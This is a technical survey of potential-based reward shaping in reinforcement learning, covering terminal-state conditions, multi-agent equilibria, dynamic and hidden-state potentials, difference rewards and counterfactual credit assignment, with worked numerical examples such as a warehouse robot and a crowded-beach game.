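Final states need separate treatment because the cancellation is incomplete if a path stops after T steps. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and its value depends on which final state the agent's actions lead to. Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the first exit and 109 for the second, so the agent prefers the exit with no original reward. This happens for any γ above 10/99.

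The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The last step's bonus then cancels the potential the agent has built up, so the total bonus is again −Φ(s₀). Grześ had earlier proposed giving no bonus on the final step, but this doesn't work because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier. Without discounting, the final states can also share any other constant potential, as in Klassen's corridor, where the goal has a potential of 9.

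Müller and Kudenko use the condition to correct an earlier result by Sun and colleagues, who had treated adding a constant to every reward as equivalent to changing the starting values. Adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. If episodes can end, the potential must be zero in the final states, which a constant bonus violates. For example, an agent that gets an extra point for every step may learn to put off finishing.

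Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends can give an agent an immediate bonus for failing. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use a potential that rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, on a grid where stepping into lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Lava is still never the best choice, because the bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same total whether it ends in lava or at the goal. But early in training, shaping with straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths in lava.

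Researchers differ on how to set the potential when an episode runs out of time. Grześ, like Müller and Kudenko, sets it to zero in this case too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged and calculate that after 324 steps at γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

### Several agents

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping does not change the Nash equilibria of a stochastic game. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, that agent can treat the others as part of the environment, and the bonuses along each path cancel as before. Its returns all change by the same amount, so its best responses stay the same. This argument applies to each agent, however many of them receive shaped rewards.

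Lu and colleagues independently proved the same result, using a separate potential Φᵢ for each agent. They also proved the converse, in the same sense as for one agent. Wiewiora's equivalence also holds in games, where an agent given a shaping bonus learns in the same way as one whose table starts at the potential.

However, shaping may change which equilibrium the agents reach. A single Q-learning agent in a Markov decision process eventually finds an optimal policy under standard conditions, so shaping affects only how long that takes. When several agents learn at once, each one's early choices change what the others experience, and the group may settle in any of several equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a game adapted from one by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky branch. In the risky branch,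 each agent chooses one of two actions. They receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: taking the safe branch, or taking the risky branch and coordinating on either action.

Both agents used Q-learning without discounting. Devlin and Kudenko ran four versions:

- **No added reward.**
- **A helpful potential** of 5 for the starting state, 10 for the risky branch and 15 for the state that follows matching choices.
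- **A misleading potential**, which moved the 15 to the state that follows mismatched choices.
- **A bonus without the potential form**, which paid 5, 10 and 30 for entering the same three states as the misleading potential.

They trained the agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 100 times.

| Added reward | Where the agents settled |
|---|---|
| None | Matching choices (+10) in 72% of cases, never mismatched ones |
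| Helpful potential | Matching choices (+10) in 100% of cases |
| Misleading potential | The safe branch (+9), never matching choices |
| Bonus without the potential form | Mismatched choices (−10) |

The misleading potential adds 5 to the reward for mismatched choices and subtracts 10 from the reward for matching ones. It could not make mismatched choices, which lose 10, an equilibrium, but it steered the agents away from the better of their existing equilibria. The last bonus changed the game itself by making mismatched choices worth the most. Excluding the 5 that every route earns for the starting state, mismatched choices are worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching choices and 9 for the safe branch.

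Agents learned faster with either potential than without shaping. Those with the misleading potential settled after about 10,000 episodes, and the unshaped agents after 29,000. After 2,000 episodes, the agents with the helpful potential were more likely to coordinate than the unshaped agents ever were.

A planner choosing both agents' actions could easily solve this game. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a common-payoff game as a single decision problem over joint actions preserves the best value, but does not show which of several equally good joint actions each agent will pick on its own. Independent learners whose choices are noisy also tend towards the equilibrium that is safer when others are unpredictable, rather than the one that has the highest payoff. In the experiment, the helpful potential overcame both problems, but the best joint policy was already worth 10 without shaping,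 and the shaped agents did not exceed that.

The condition on final states also matters here. Devlin and Kudenko had not considered it, and Lu and colleagues stated it without explaining why it is needed. Grześ shows that in the same game, if episodes end in the state that follows mismatched choices, giving that state a large enough potential creates a new equilibrium. With a potential of 30 for that state, zero for all others and no discounting, mismatched choices would earn −10 + 30 = 20, twice as much as matching ones.

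### Potentials that change during training

Designers often don't know a good potential in advance and want to improve it as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extend the theorem to potentials that depend on time as well as state. The added reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. The amount that the agent gains on arriving in a state is thus the amount it gives back on leaving, even if the designer has changed that state's potential in the meantime. The terms cancel as before, so optimal policies and Nash equilibria stay the same.

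Reward shaping is no longer equivalent to setting starting values if the potential changes during training, because values written into the table beforehand cannot reflect the change. Two agents that start out equivalent can therefore choose different actions once the potential changes.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with potentials that never converged. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, they gave each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. The agent still learned the shortest route, though it took longer than an agent without shaping. It also learned the route when the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal.

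In another experiment, the two agents in a version of Boutilier's game received random potentials. The safe branch paid 5 instead of 9, and training lasted only 500 episodes. The unshaped agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials did so more often, even when the potentials favoured the state that follows mismatched choices. Uniformly random potentials contain no knowledge of the game. They helped by changing how the agents explored, so an improvement after adding a reward is weak evidence that the reward carried useful information.

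Later work builds on the extension. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training and relies on the 2012 theorem to guarantee that this introduces no bias. If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the bonuses along a path add up to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which varies with the agent's first action, so designers have to correct for this when they read a policy off the learned values. Forbes and colleagues recount that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bonus into a changing potential over states and actions in 2015, and that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy.

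*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training and examines when the guarantees still hold under common techniques such as rescaling rewards or reusing stored experience. It is not yet known how quickly a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

### The knowledge in a potential

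In all these results, the potential is a function of a state that the agent already sees, so an agent with the formula could compute every bonus itself. The designer contributes knowledge about how good each state is.

In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, as Klassen describes it, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal in the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with a probability of 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The agent always observes which cell it is in, but at first it has no information about where the goal is or how reliable its moves are. The potential is a rough estimate based on both facts, calculated as minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. These facts stay the same, like the prize that is always behind the left door, so an unshaped agent could also learn to act on them from enough experience, but shaping reduced the time this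 took.

Using V* as the potential gives agents as much of this knowledge as a function of the state can hold. Lu and colleagues show that an agent can then compare actions by their expected immediate rewards alone, because the potential already accounts for everything that comes later. They add that a designer would usually need a full model of the environment to compute V*, so in practice it has to be approximated. Even the exact V* would not raise the best achievable score. When agents see the state, a reward has no hidden facts to supply, and J* already equals what a fully informed agent could earn.

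Devlin and Kudenko suggest in their 2011 paper that the same arguments extend to agents with partial views if the potential depends on their observations instead of the full state. Each agent's bonus would then depend only on what it sees. For example, a warehouse robot's potential could be based on its distance from the next shelf, which its own sensors measure. The robot would not learn from the bonus whether a pallet is blocking aisle 7, because the potential does not depend on the pallet.

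## Shaping rewards computed from a hidden state

The warehouse controller has information on whether a pallet is blocking aisle 7, so it could give the robots a potential that depends on the pallet. For example, the potential could be −10 for a robot in aisle 7 while the aisle is blocked, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a robot that turns into the blocked aisle loses 10 and gets the 10 back when it leaves. When the aisle is clear, the same moves earn no shaping reward.

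The invariance theorem assumes that the agent sees the state on which the potential depends, but this assumption is unnecessary as long as the reward serves only as an objective. None of the works discussed here states the result for a potential that depends on a hidden state, so the derivation below is original, as are this section's numerical examples.

### Why the bonuses still cancel

In any POMDP, under any policy π that the agent can follow, each run passes through hidden states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and the controller adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. After T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on the states the system passed through, so it is the same whether or not the agent observes them. If the first term vanishes, the total is −Φ(s₀).

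The agent may not know s₀, but the expected total is

−E[Φ(S₀)] = −Σₛ b⁰(s)Φ(s)

where b⁰ is the probability distribution over starting states. The system draws its starting state before the agent does anything, so no policy can affect this number. If the original reward is the designer's objective, the shaped return of every policy is therefore

J_Φ(π) = J(π) − Σₛ b⁰(s)Φ(s)

The equation holds for policies with or without memory, and for randomised ones. A guarantee that covered only the best policy for an agent that sees the state would be of little use to the robot, because a partially observing agent often cannot follow that policy. As in fully observed problems, the ranking of all policies stays the same, so the best policy among those the robot can follow stays the best, and J* doesn't change.

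The average bonus also has the potential form. Write Φ̄(h) = Σₛ P(s | h)Φ(s) for the expected potential after history h. If the agent takes action a and its history becomes h′, the bonus it should expect is

γE[Φ̄(h′) | h, a] − Φ̄(h)

This is ordinary shaping with a potential that depends on the agent's own history, so the robot could compute an equivalent bonus for itself.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest published theorem, which allows the potential to depend on any variables. It proves that shaping preserves the optimal policies of a task that ends at step N if the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ never depends on the action at step t. A hidden-state potential that is zero at the end meets this condition, because the action at step t cannot change the state at step t. Forbes and colleagues list POMDPs among the settings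 their method covers. However, they also list POMDPs for Grześ's method while noting that his paper does not mention them, so the list shows which extensions seem compatible and does not mean that each was proved separately.

Hidden-state potentials meet the condition for claiming invariance in Bahrpeyma's survey of changing rewards. If a potential depends on additional information, invariance can be claimed only over a process whose state or history contains enough information to evaluate the potential. A POMDP's hidden state is part of the process, even though the agent does not observe it. The survey's discussion of partial observability concerns beliefs rather than hidden states.

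### The conditions

Some conditions carry over from the fully observed case. If an episode can go on forever, the potential must be bounded and γ must be below 1. The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. The bonus must also leave the agent's possible policies, the starting distribution and the environment's dynamics unchanged. In particular, the agent must not base its actions on the bonuses it receives.

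A controller that learns the hidden state late can also introduce errors when it corrects earlier bonuses. Suppose it spots the pallet only when it reviews the day's footage, then recomputes the bonuses before training on them. If it recomputes both terms of every bonus with the same potential, the terms still cancel. If it corrects only the potential for arriving in a state, a robot that entered and left aisle 7 loses 10 on the way in and gets nothing back on the way out. Bahrpeyma draws the same distinction for stored experience that a learner reuses after the potential has changed.

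The result concerns only average returns, and shaping can still change how risky a policy is when the state is hidden. An agent that sees the state knows Φ(s₀), so shaping shifts all its possible returns by the same known amount. If the state is hidden, the agent doesn't know the size of the shift, which can vary with the state. Suppose the agent in the two-door problem has no sensor, and the potential is 10 if the prize is on the left and −10 if it is on the right. Every action ends the episode, so the bonus is −10 if the prize is on the left and +10 if it is on the right. Opening the left door now yields 10 − 10 or −10 + 10, which is 0 either way, while leaving yields −10 or +10. Without shaping, leaving was safe and opening the left door was risky. The averages are still all 0, but a risk-averse agent would change its behaviour.

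### Several agents

In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent has its own observations and its own reward. If each agent i has a potential Φᵢ that depends on the hidden state, the same calculation gives

J_{i,Φ}(π₁, …, πₙ) = Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) − Σₛ b⁰(s)Φᵢ(s)

for every combination of policies. An agent that changes its own policy gains or loses exactly as much as it did before shaping, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. For a team with one shared reward, the ranking of joint policies also stays the same. This goes further than Devlin and Kudenko's suggestion of basing potentials on observations, because the potential can depend on facts that none of the agents observe. It can even depend on a counterfactual, as in Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014).

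### Starting values no longer reproduce the bonus

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values fails when one observation covers states with different potentials. Suppose two states look the same to the agent, with potentials of 4 and 0. In either state, taking action a earns 1 and ends the episode. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting entry of 0, the shaped agent's first update depends on which state it is in:

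- In the state with a potential of 4, the shaped reward is 1 − 4 = −3, so the entry changes by −0.3.
- In the state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1, so the entry changes by +0.1.

An unshaped agent whose entry starts at c updates that entry by 0.1(1 − c) in both states. Matching the shaped agent would require c to be 4 in one state and 0 in the other, but the agent has only one entry for both.

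The equivalence fails for much the same reason as when a potential changes during training. For an agent that cannot tell the two states apart, the same observation has a potential of 4 on one visit and 0 on the next. The resulting difference in behaviour may be permanent for an agent with a partial view, although Devlin and Kudenko point out that it is only temporary for a single agent that sees the state.

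### Learners that rely on the latest observation

The difference can last because some learning algorithms do not maximise the return when the state is hidden. Q-learning bootstraps, meaning it estimates an action's value by adding the immediate reward to its own estimate of the next situation's value. If that situation covers several hidden states, the estimate is an average over them.

Suppose a robot with no memory comes to a junction. A left turn leads to bay A and a right turn to bay B, which looks identical. Unloading ends the episode and earns 10 in bay A but nothing in bay B. Turning right earns 1 immediately. With γ = 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 1.

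If the robot turns each way half the time during training, its single entry for unloading approaches 5. It therefore values turning left at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and turning right at 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so it turns right when training ends. Training with a different mix of turns would not help, because any change in the entry for unloading affects both turns equally.

Now the controller adds shaping with a potential of 10 for bay A and 0 for everything else. Turning left earns an immediate bonus of 9, and unloading in bay A earns 10 − 10 = 0.

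| | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for unloading | 5 | 0 |
| Entry for turning left | 4.5 | 9 |
| Entry for turning right | 5.5 | 1 |
| Choice after training | Right | Left |
| Score on the designer's objective | 1 | 9 |

Shaping did not change the return of either turn, since the starting potential is 0. It changed the robot's estimates, because the bonus for turning left arrived before the robot lost track of which bay it was in. Shaping can also lead the robot to a worse choice. If turning left earned the extra point instead, the unshaped robot would turn left and earn 10. A potential that mistakenly assigned the 10 to bay B would then make it turn right and earn nothing.

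Convergence results for Q-learning explain this in general. Sinha and Mahajan describe conditions under which Q-learning converges in a POMDP even though the situations the agent distinguishes do not determine what happens next. The policy used during training must lead to stable long-run frequencies and keep trying every action in every situation, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) proves a similar result for a family of related methods, which converge to the solution of an artificial MDP whose states are the situations the agent distinguishes. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) points out that the solution also depends on how the agent behaved during training.

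The robot's artificial MDP has only one bay, with an average potential of 5. A bonus based on that average would add 4.5 to each turn and leave the robot's choice unchanged. The controller's actual bonus is 9 for one turn and 0 for the other. This bonus does not have the potential form in the artificial MDP, so the invariance theorem does not guarantee that the solution there stays the same.

The shaped robot still doesn't exceed J*, which is 9, because always turning left was one of its possible policies from the start. The bonus helped it learn a lasting fact about the building. If the bays swapped places at random each day, turning left would earn the bonus on only half the days. The shaped robot would then value turning left at 4.5 and right at 5.5, and turning right would be the better policy.

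The robot could also have learned to turn left without shaping. If it remembered which way it had turned, it would have a separate entry for each bay. An algorithm that averaged the complete returns after each turn would also find the correct values of 9 and 1.

### Seeing the bonus and being paid it

When an agent receives shaping rewards while it acts, the rewards count towards its score and their values become observations. Researchers can separate these two effects by comparing agents subject to only one of them with an agent subject to both.

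Suppose the agent in the two-door problem gets its 85% accurate reading and must then walk up to one of the doors. After that, it can open that door, cross over and open the other one, or leave. The potential is 5 while the agent stands in front of the prize door and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting. Walking up to the prize door earns a bonus of 5, and the next action brings a penalty of 5, whatever it is. There is no bonus or later penalty for walking up to the empty door.

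An agent that never sees the first bonus still does best by following its sensor, which earns 7. An agent that sees this bonus before choosing knows where the prize is, so it earns 10 every time. It opens the door in front of it if the bonus is 5 and crosses over if the bonus is 0.

| | Bonus does not count towards the score | Bonus counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not see the bonus | 7 | 7 |
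| Agent sees the bonus | 10 | 10 |

The whole gain of 3 comes from the agent seeing the bonus. Adding the bonus to its reward makes no difference in either row, because the bonuses of 5 and −5 cancel under every policy, including the new policies that react to them.

If an agent knows the starting potential and can separate potential-based bonuses from its other rewards, receiving the bonuses is equivalent to being told the current potential after every move. It can calculate each new potential from the bonus F and the previous potential, since Φ(s′) = (F + Φ(s))/γ. This would add nothing if the potential depended only on the agent's known position, but would reveal the full state if every state had a different potential. In a game, policies that use this information enlarge the policy sets, which may then have different equilibria, so the guarantee for Nash equilibria no longer applies.

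### Potentials over beliefs

A designer can also base the potential on the agent's belief instead of the hidden state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) uses belief-based potentials to help agents that plan while they act and have time to look only a few steps ahead.

For example, suppose that reading the sensor in the original two-door problem costs 1. An agent that looks one step ahead expects a reward of 0 from opening a door or leaving and −1 from reading the sensor, so it never reads the sensor. Let p be the agent's probability that the prize is on the left, and set the potential to |20p − 10|, the value of the better door. The potential starts at 0 and becomes 7 after either reading. Ignoring discounting, the shaped reward for reading the sensor is −1 + 7 = 6, which equals the true value of reading it and then opening the door it indicates.

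The shaped reward helps because the agent's plan stops before the actual run does. The potential at the end of the plan does not cancel, so it serves as an estimate of later rewards. If the agent set that potential to zero, reading the sensor would again look like a loss of 1. Grześ reports that Eck and colleagues later proved that the best policy stays the same in the limit of an infinite planning horizon. He describes his own rule, which sets the final potential to zero, as complementary to their result.

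Eck and colleagues tested the method on RockSample, a standard problem in which an agent moves around a grid with rocks of unknown quality. It can check rocks before deciding whether to sample them. Sampling a good rock earns 10, sampling a bad one costs 10, and leaving the grid earns 10. They compared three potentials:

- **TopBelief** measured how certain the agent was about the rocks.
- **ClosestDistance** favoured being near a rock that the agent was still unsure about, where its checks are more accurate.
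- **NoExit** favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving.

At the shortest planning horizons, all three earned more of the original reward than planning without shaping, and none did significantly worse at longer horizons. NoExit did much better than unshaped planning. With a short horizon, the unshaped agent tended to take the guaranteed reward of 10 for leaving and miss the good rocks.

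These potentials use no information from outside the agent's history, because the agent computes its belief from its own observations and actions, using a model of the problem that it already has. One form that Eck and colleagues propose, the expected potential under the belief, equals the Φ̄ that a hidden-state potential averages out to. An agent that can maintain a correct belief can therefore compute this bonus without the controller.

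### Landmarks

Many learning agents have no model from which to compute a belief. *Landmark Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning with Hidden States* (Demir, Çilden and Polat, 2019) avoids the problem of ambiguous observations by giving potentials only to landmarks, which are situations that the agent can match to exactly one hidden state. The agent receives a bonus only when it gets from landmark l to landmark l′. The bonus is γV(l′) − V(l), where V is an estimate of each landmark's value.

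They tested this in a grid with six rooms, where the agent observes only its approximate distance from the walls in each direction, so the rooms look much alike. Most of the landmarks are at the narrow passages between rooms. The reward is −0.01 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal. Adding the bonus to an existing algorithm for problems with landmarks made the agent learn faster and find a better policy, on average over 100 runs.

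The designer has to tell the agent in advance which situations are landmarks, a lasting fact about the building that the agent's early experience might not reveal. But the agent recognises the landmarks from its own observations and learns their values from its own experience, so the bonus doesn't depend on any current fact that the agent's history leaves out.

Demir and colleagues support their method with this experiment but do not prove that it preserves the best policy. The bonuses do not cancel exactly when γ is below 1 and the landmarks are several steps apart. Suppose a landmark has a value of 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the next landmark is five steps away. The agent gives back the 0.5 only on the fifth step, when discounting has reduced it to about 0.33, so it keeps about 0.17 and would keep more on a slower route.

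A potential that depends on the agent's past would fix this. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the bonuses still cancel if the potential depends on the whole sequence of states visited so far. They use such a potential to reward an agent for each subgoal it reaches. The same argument works for histories of observations. The potential could therefore stay at the value of the last landmark until the agent reaches the next one. This would add a penalty of 0.05 for each step in between and remove the advantage of the slower route.

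## Team rewards that depend on other agents' unseen actions

The facts hidden from a team member include its teammates' actions, which also affect any reward based on the team's results. If the warehouse rewards every robot for the total number of orders shipped, a robot that did nothing useful all morning still gets a high reward when the others worked well.

The credit-assignment problem is working out which actions led to a reward. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two parts, finding out when the helpful actions happened and which agents took them. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives an example of the second part. One agent sees a resource and mistakenly walks away from it. At the same time, another agent collects a resource, so the team's reward is positive and the first agent may learn to walk away from resources.

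### Three rewards for a crowded beach

Devlin and colleagues studied this problem with 100 agents on a beach that has five sections, numbered 0 to 4. Half the agents start on section 1 and half on section 3. Each agent senses only which section it is on. All the agents then move at once, each going one section left or right or staying put. A section with x visitors is worth

L(x) = x·exp(−x/7)

which is highest at its capacity of seven visitors. Devlin and colleagues compare three basic rewards:

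- **The local reward** is the value L(x) of the agent's own section.
- **The global reward**, G, is the total value of all five sections, which is also the designer's objective.
- **The difference reward**, D, is G minus what G would be without the agent.

An agent affects the value of its own section only, so the other four cancel and D = L(x) − L(x − 1). For the eighth visitor to a section, this is

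D = 8·exp(−8/7) − 7·exp(−1) = 2.551 − 2.575 ≈ −0.02

The eighth visitor's local reward is 2.55, close to the maximum, but the reward for the beach as a whole would be slightly higher without that visitor. One visitor above capacity does little harm, and the harm from each extra visitor is greatest at about twice the capacity.

| Visitors to the section | Value of the section | Difference reward of each visitor |
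|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 2.58 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2.55 | −0.02 |
| 15 | 1.76 | −0.13 |
| 20 | 1.15 | −0.11 |
| 72 | 0.002 | −0.0003 |

Adding agents to a section that is already badly overcrowded loses little value, so the best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total of 10.30. Spreading the agents evenly, with 20 on each section, gives only 5.74.

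Suppose the agents are in the best arrangement and one of the 72 considers joining a section with seven visitors. Its local reward would rise from 0.002 to 2.55, so an agent that maximises its local reward moves. If others do the same, they can end up evenly spread, and then no agent gains by moving because a section with 21 visitors is worth less than one with 20. That first move would lower the global reward by 0.024. It would lower the agent's difference reward by the same amount, because the term D subtracts does not depend on where the agent goes.

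An agent can easily miss a change of 0.024 in the global reward, which also changes whenever any of the other 99 agents moves to a different section. The agent's difference reward depends on the others only through the number of agents on its own section. The difference reward is easier to learn from than the global reward because it contains less information about the other agents.

### Average and current crowding

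The agents use Q-learning with one table entry for each section and move, regardless of the headcount. As in the two-door problem, each entry therefore comes to reflect an average over many days rather than the current crowding.

For example, suppose a section has six other visitors on half of the days and ten on the rest, and an agent can't tell in advance which it will be. Joining them earns a difference reward of 0.029 when there are six and −0.111 when there are ten, or −0.041 on average. An agent that could instead stay on a very crowded section, for a reward of almost 0, learns to stay there. If it saw the headcount before moving, it could join when there are six, stay when there are ten, and earn 0.014 on average.

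An agent can receive a reward of −0.111 even if it chose well given what it knew. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, distinguishes decision errors from information gaps, in which the agent lacked a critical fact and no available action could have compensated. According to the survey, most current methods do not make this distinction explicitly. Comparing average rewards partly makes up for this, because the agent is then comparing actions under the same information.

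An agent that received the exact value of D and knew the formula could work out the headcount on its section, since no other headcount gives the same value as eight visitors. But in these experiments, D only updates the table.

### Combining difference rewards with shaping

Devlin and colleagues combine difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways. The first, Counterfactual as Potential (CaP), gives each agent the global reward plus a shaping bonus. The potential is the score that the team would get without the agent:

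G + γG(s′₋ᵢ) − G(s₋ᵢ)

Here s₋ᵢ is the state with agent i removed. This potential depends on the other agents' positions, which agent i does not see, but it still preserves the Nash equilibria of the game with the global reward. The designer also doesn't need to write a potential by hand.

The second method, Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP), adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward:

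D + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

DRiP preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may not be the equilibria of the original game. Devlin and colleagues infer this from the converse of the invariance theorem, which implies that difference rewards change the equilibria in at least one problem. They don't give an example, but a simple one has two robots and a single order worth 10 to the team. Either robot can deliver the order, and the first can block the second's way before delivering it, which lowers the team's score by 1. If the first robot doesn't block, its difference reward is 0, because the second robot could have delivered the order without it. If it blocks and then delivers the order, its difference rewards add up to 10 − 1 = 9, because the second robot could not have made the delivery. The first robot therefore earns more by blocking, although this lowers the team's score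 from 10 to 9.

This problem arises when the designer removes the agent from each moment separately but keeps the effects that its earlier actions had on others. It does not arise on the beach, because no agent there can affect where the others go.

Devlin and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times and reported standard errors. In the one-move version of the beach problem, agents with the local reward did worst, those with the global reward did significantly better, and those with the difference reward did significantly better still. DRiP did best and converged 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone. They counted learning as converged at the first ten consecutive episodes that all scored within 5% of the average over the last 150. CaP beat the global reward alone, but not the global reward with a hand-written potential. When each episode lasted five moves, CaP beat both versions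 of the global reward, and DRiP again did best.

In the second domain, four agents start near the centre of a grid and have to observe four points of interest near its corners. Only the best observation of each point counts. Three points are worth 1 and the fourth, chosen at random before each run, is worth 5. The hand-written potential is the agent's distance from the centre, so it contains no information about where the points are or which is most valuable.

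On a 10 × 10 grid, local rewards did as well as difference rewards because the agents seldom got in each other's way. CaP again beat the global reward alone. On a 100 × 100 grid, where 5% of actions failed and the agents could distinguish only coarse blocks of cells, local rewards did better than difference rewards. DRiP did best on both grids, and on the larger one it improved on the difference reward alone by 196%.

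### A plan in the potential

On the beach, the hand-written potential assigns agents to sections by their identity numbers. It is 10 for an agent on its assigned section and 0 elsewhere:

| Agents | Assigned section |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | 0 |
| 7–13 | 1 |
| 14–85 | 2 |
| 86–92 | 3 |
| 93–99 | 4 |

This plan is the best arrangement, with the crowd in the middle. Devlin and colleagues write that the potential provides "a very high amount of information to the agents". The agents could not have observed the plan. But because the potential depends only on an agent's number and current section, it contains no information about where the other agents currently are.

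The plan does not raise J*. The policy "agent 0 goes to section 0, agent 1 goes to section 0", and so on, was available from the start and scores 10.30, which even agents that saw the whole beach before moving could not beat. In the one-move version, about 10³¹ different assignments achieve this score, and each is a Nash equilibrium, so the agents only need to settle on one. The potential selects an equilibrium but provides no information about the state.

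Such an agreement can still be valuable. If all the agents had to follow one randomised rule based only on their starting section, the number in each section would vary from day to day, and the best average score would be about 9.7. Using identity numbers to give agents different roles adds the remaining 0.6. Because each agent has its own table, they can learn different roles without the potential, but they have to find a workable division by trial and error.

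Devlin and colleagues also tried three other potentials in the one-move version:

- **Middle** gives every agent 10 for being on section 2.
- **Spread** uses identity numbers to assign 20 agents to each section.
- **Overcrowd All** gives 10 for being on any section with 8 to 13 visitors.

Middle worked best with the global reward, even though it treats all agents alike. Spread also gives the agents a plan, but a poor one. It isn't an equilibrium, because moving one agent from a section of 20 to another would slightly increase the total. Overcrowd All is the only one of the four potentials that depends on a fact the agents can't see, the current headcount. Devlin and colleagues identify it as the one that worsened the final result. In this experiment, good advice about where to go helped more than a bonus computed from hidden facts.

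### Computing what would have happened otherwise

In the beach problem, a formula gives the team's score without a particular agent. In more complicated problems, the designer may have to simulate it. Moghaddasi (2026) did this with eight agents that fight a simulated forest fire, in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Each agent sees the part of the map around it and a coarse summary of the fire, but not its teammates' positions. After every step, the simulator replays the step without one agent's water or firebreak. The agent's reward is the amount of burning its action prevented.

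The teams' average burn score (lower is better) was 26.6% with a shared reward, 24.7% with a local reward for working near the fire, and 20.9% with the difference reward. Each average covers the middle half of eight training runs. The difference reward produced a lower burn score than each of the other rewards in all eight paired comparisons.

The replay uses the same random numbers for the fire's spread as the original step, so the effects of chance largely cancel out. In a test under an earlier version of the rules, using separate random numbers made the variance of the difference reward 934 times larger. Here too, the subtraction helps by removing the effects of events that the agent neither saw nor caused.

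Moghaddasi also tested a learned substitute for the replay, modelled on COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). It estimates how much better an agent's action was than its average action, using a network that has more information than the agents do. Teams trained this way scored 27.0%, no better than teams trained with the shared reward. In four runs that Moghaddasi examined, the network predicted the team's results well but overestimated the effects of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42.

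A designer may be able to compute a useful difference reward without seeing the full state. In *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, Agogino and Tumer (2005) trained 30 simulated rovers to observe points of interest. They judged rewards by two properties. The first is alignment, or how often a change in an agent's behaviour moves its own reward and the team's reward in the same direction. The second is how much the agent's reward depends on its own behaviour compared with other agents' behaviour.

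One version of the difference reward used only the rovers within a single move's distance, which covers less than 3% of the area. When the points of interest were fixed, this limited version did better than the full difference reward because it was less noisy and still reasonably well aligned. When the points moved between episodes, the full version did best, but the limited version still did much better than the global reward.

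Researchers have also applied the idea to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards each model according to how the team's result changes when its contribution is removed. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) points out a problem with this approach. When one model's findings are missing, the model that writes the final report works from an unusual input, so the difference in reward also reflects how well that model copes with the gap.

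### Hidden gifts

Kapoor and colleagues note that methods based on difference rewards struggle when rewards are rare or come late. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) study a small task in which the reward is rare, comes late, and depends on an action that the other agent usually doesn't see.

Two agents move around a 4 × 4 grid that contains a locked door for each of them but only one key. Each agent sees the nine cells around it. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 once both doors are open, which ends the episode. The first agent to open its door therefore has to drop the key so that the other can use it. Malenfant and Richards call this a hidden gift because an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it and left it there.

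The agents can earn the collective reward only if one of them gives up the key by dropping it, which is the gift. The reward arrives when the episode is over, so they can use it only for training, and at first they can learn little from it. If an untrained partner would use a dropped key in only 2% of episodes, dropping the key is worth 0.02 on average. The gift becomes more valuable as the partner improves, but the partner can't practise opening its door while the first agent holds on to the key.

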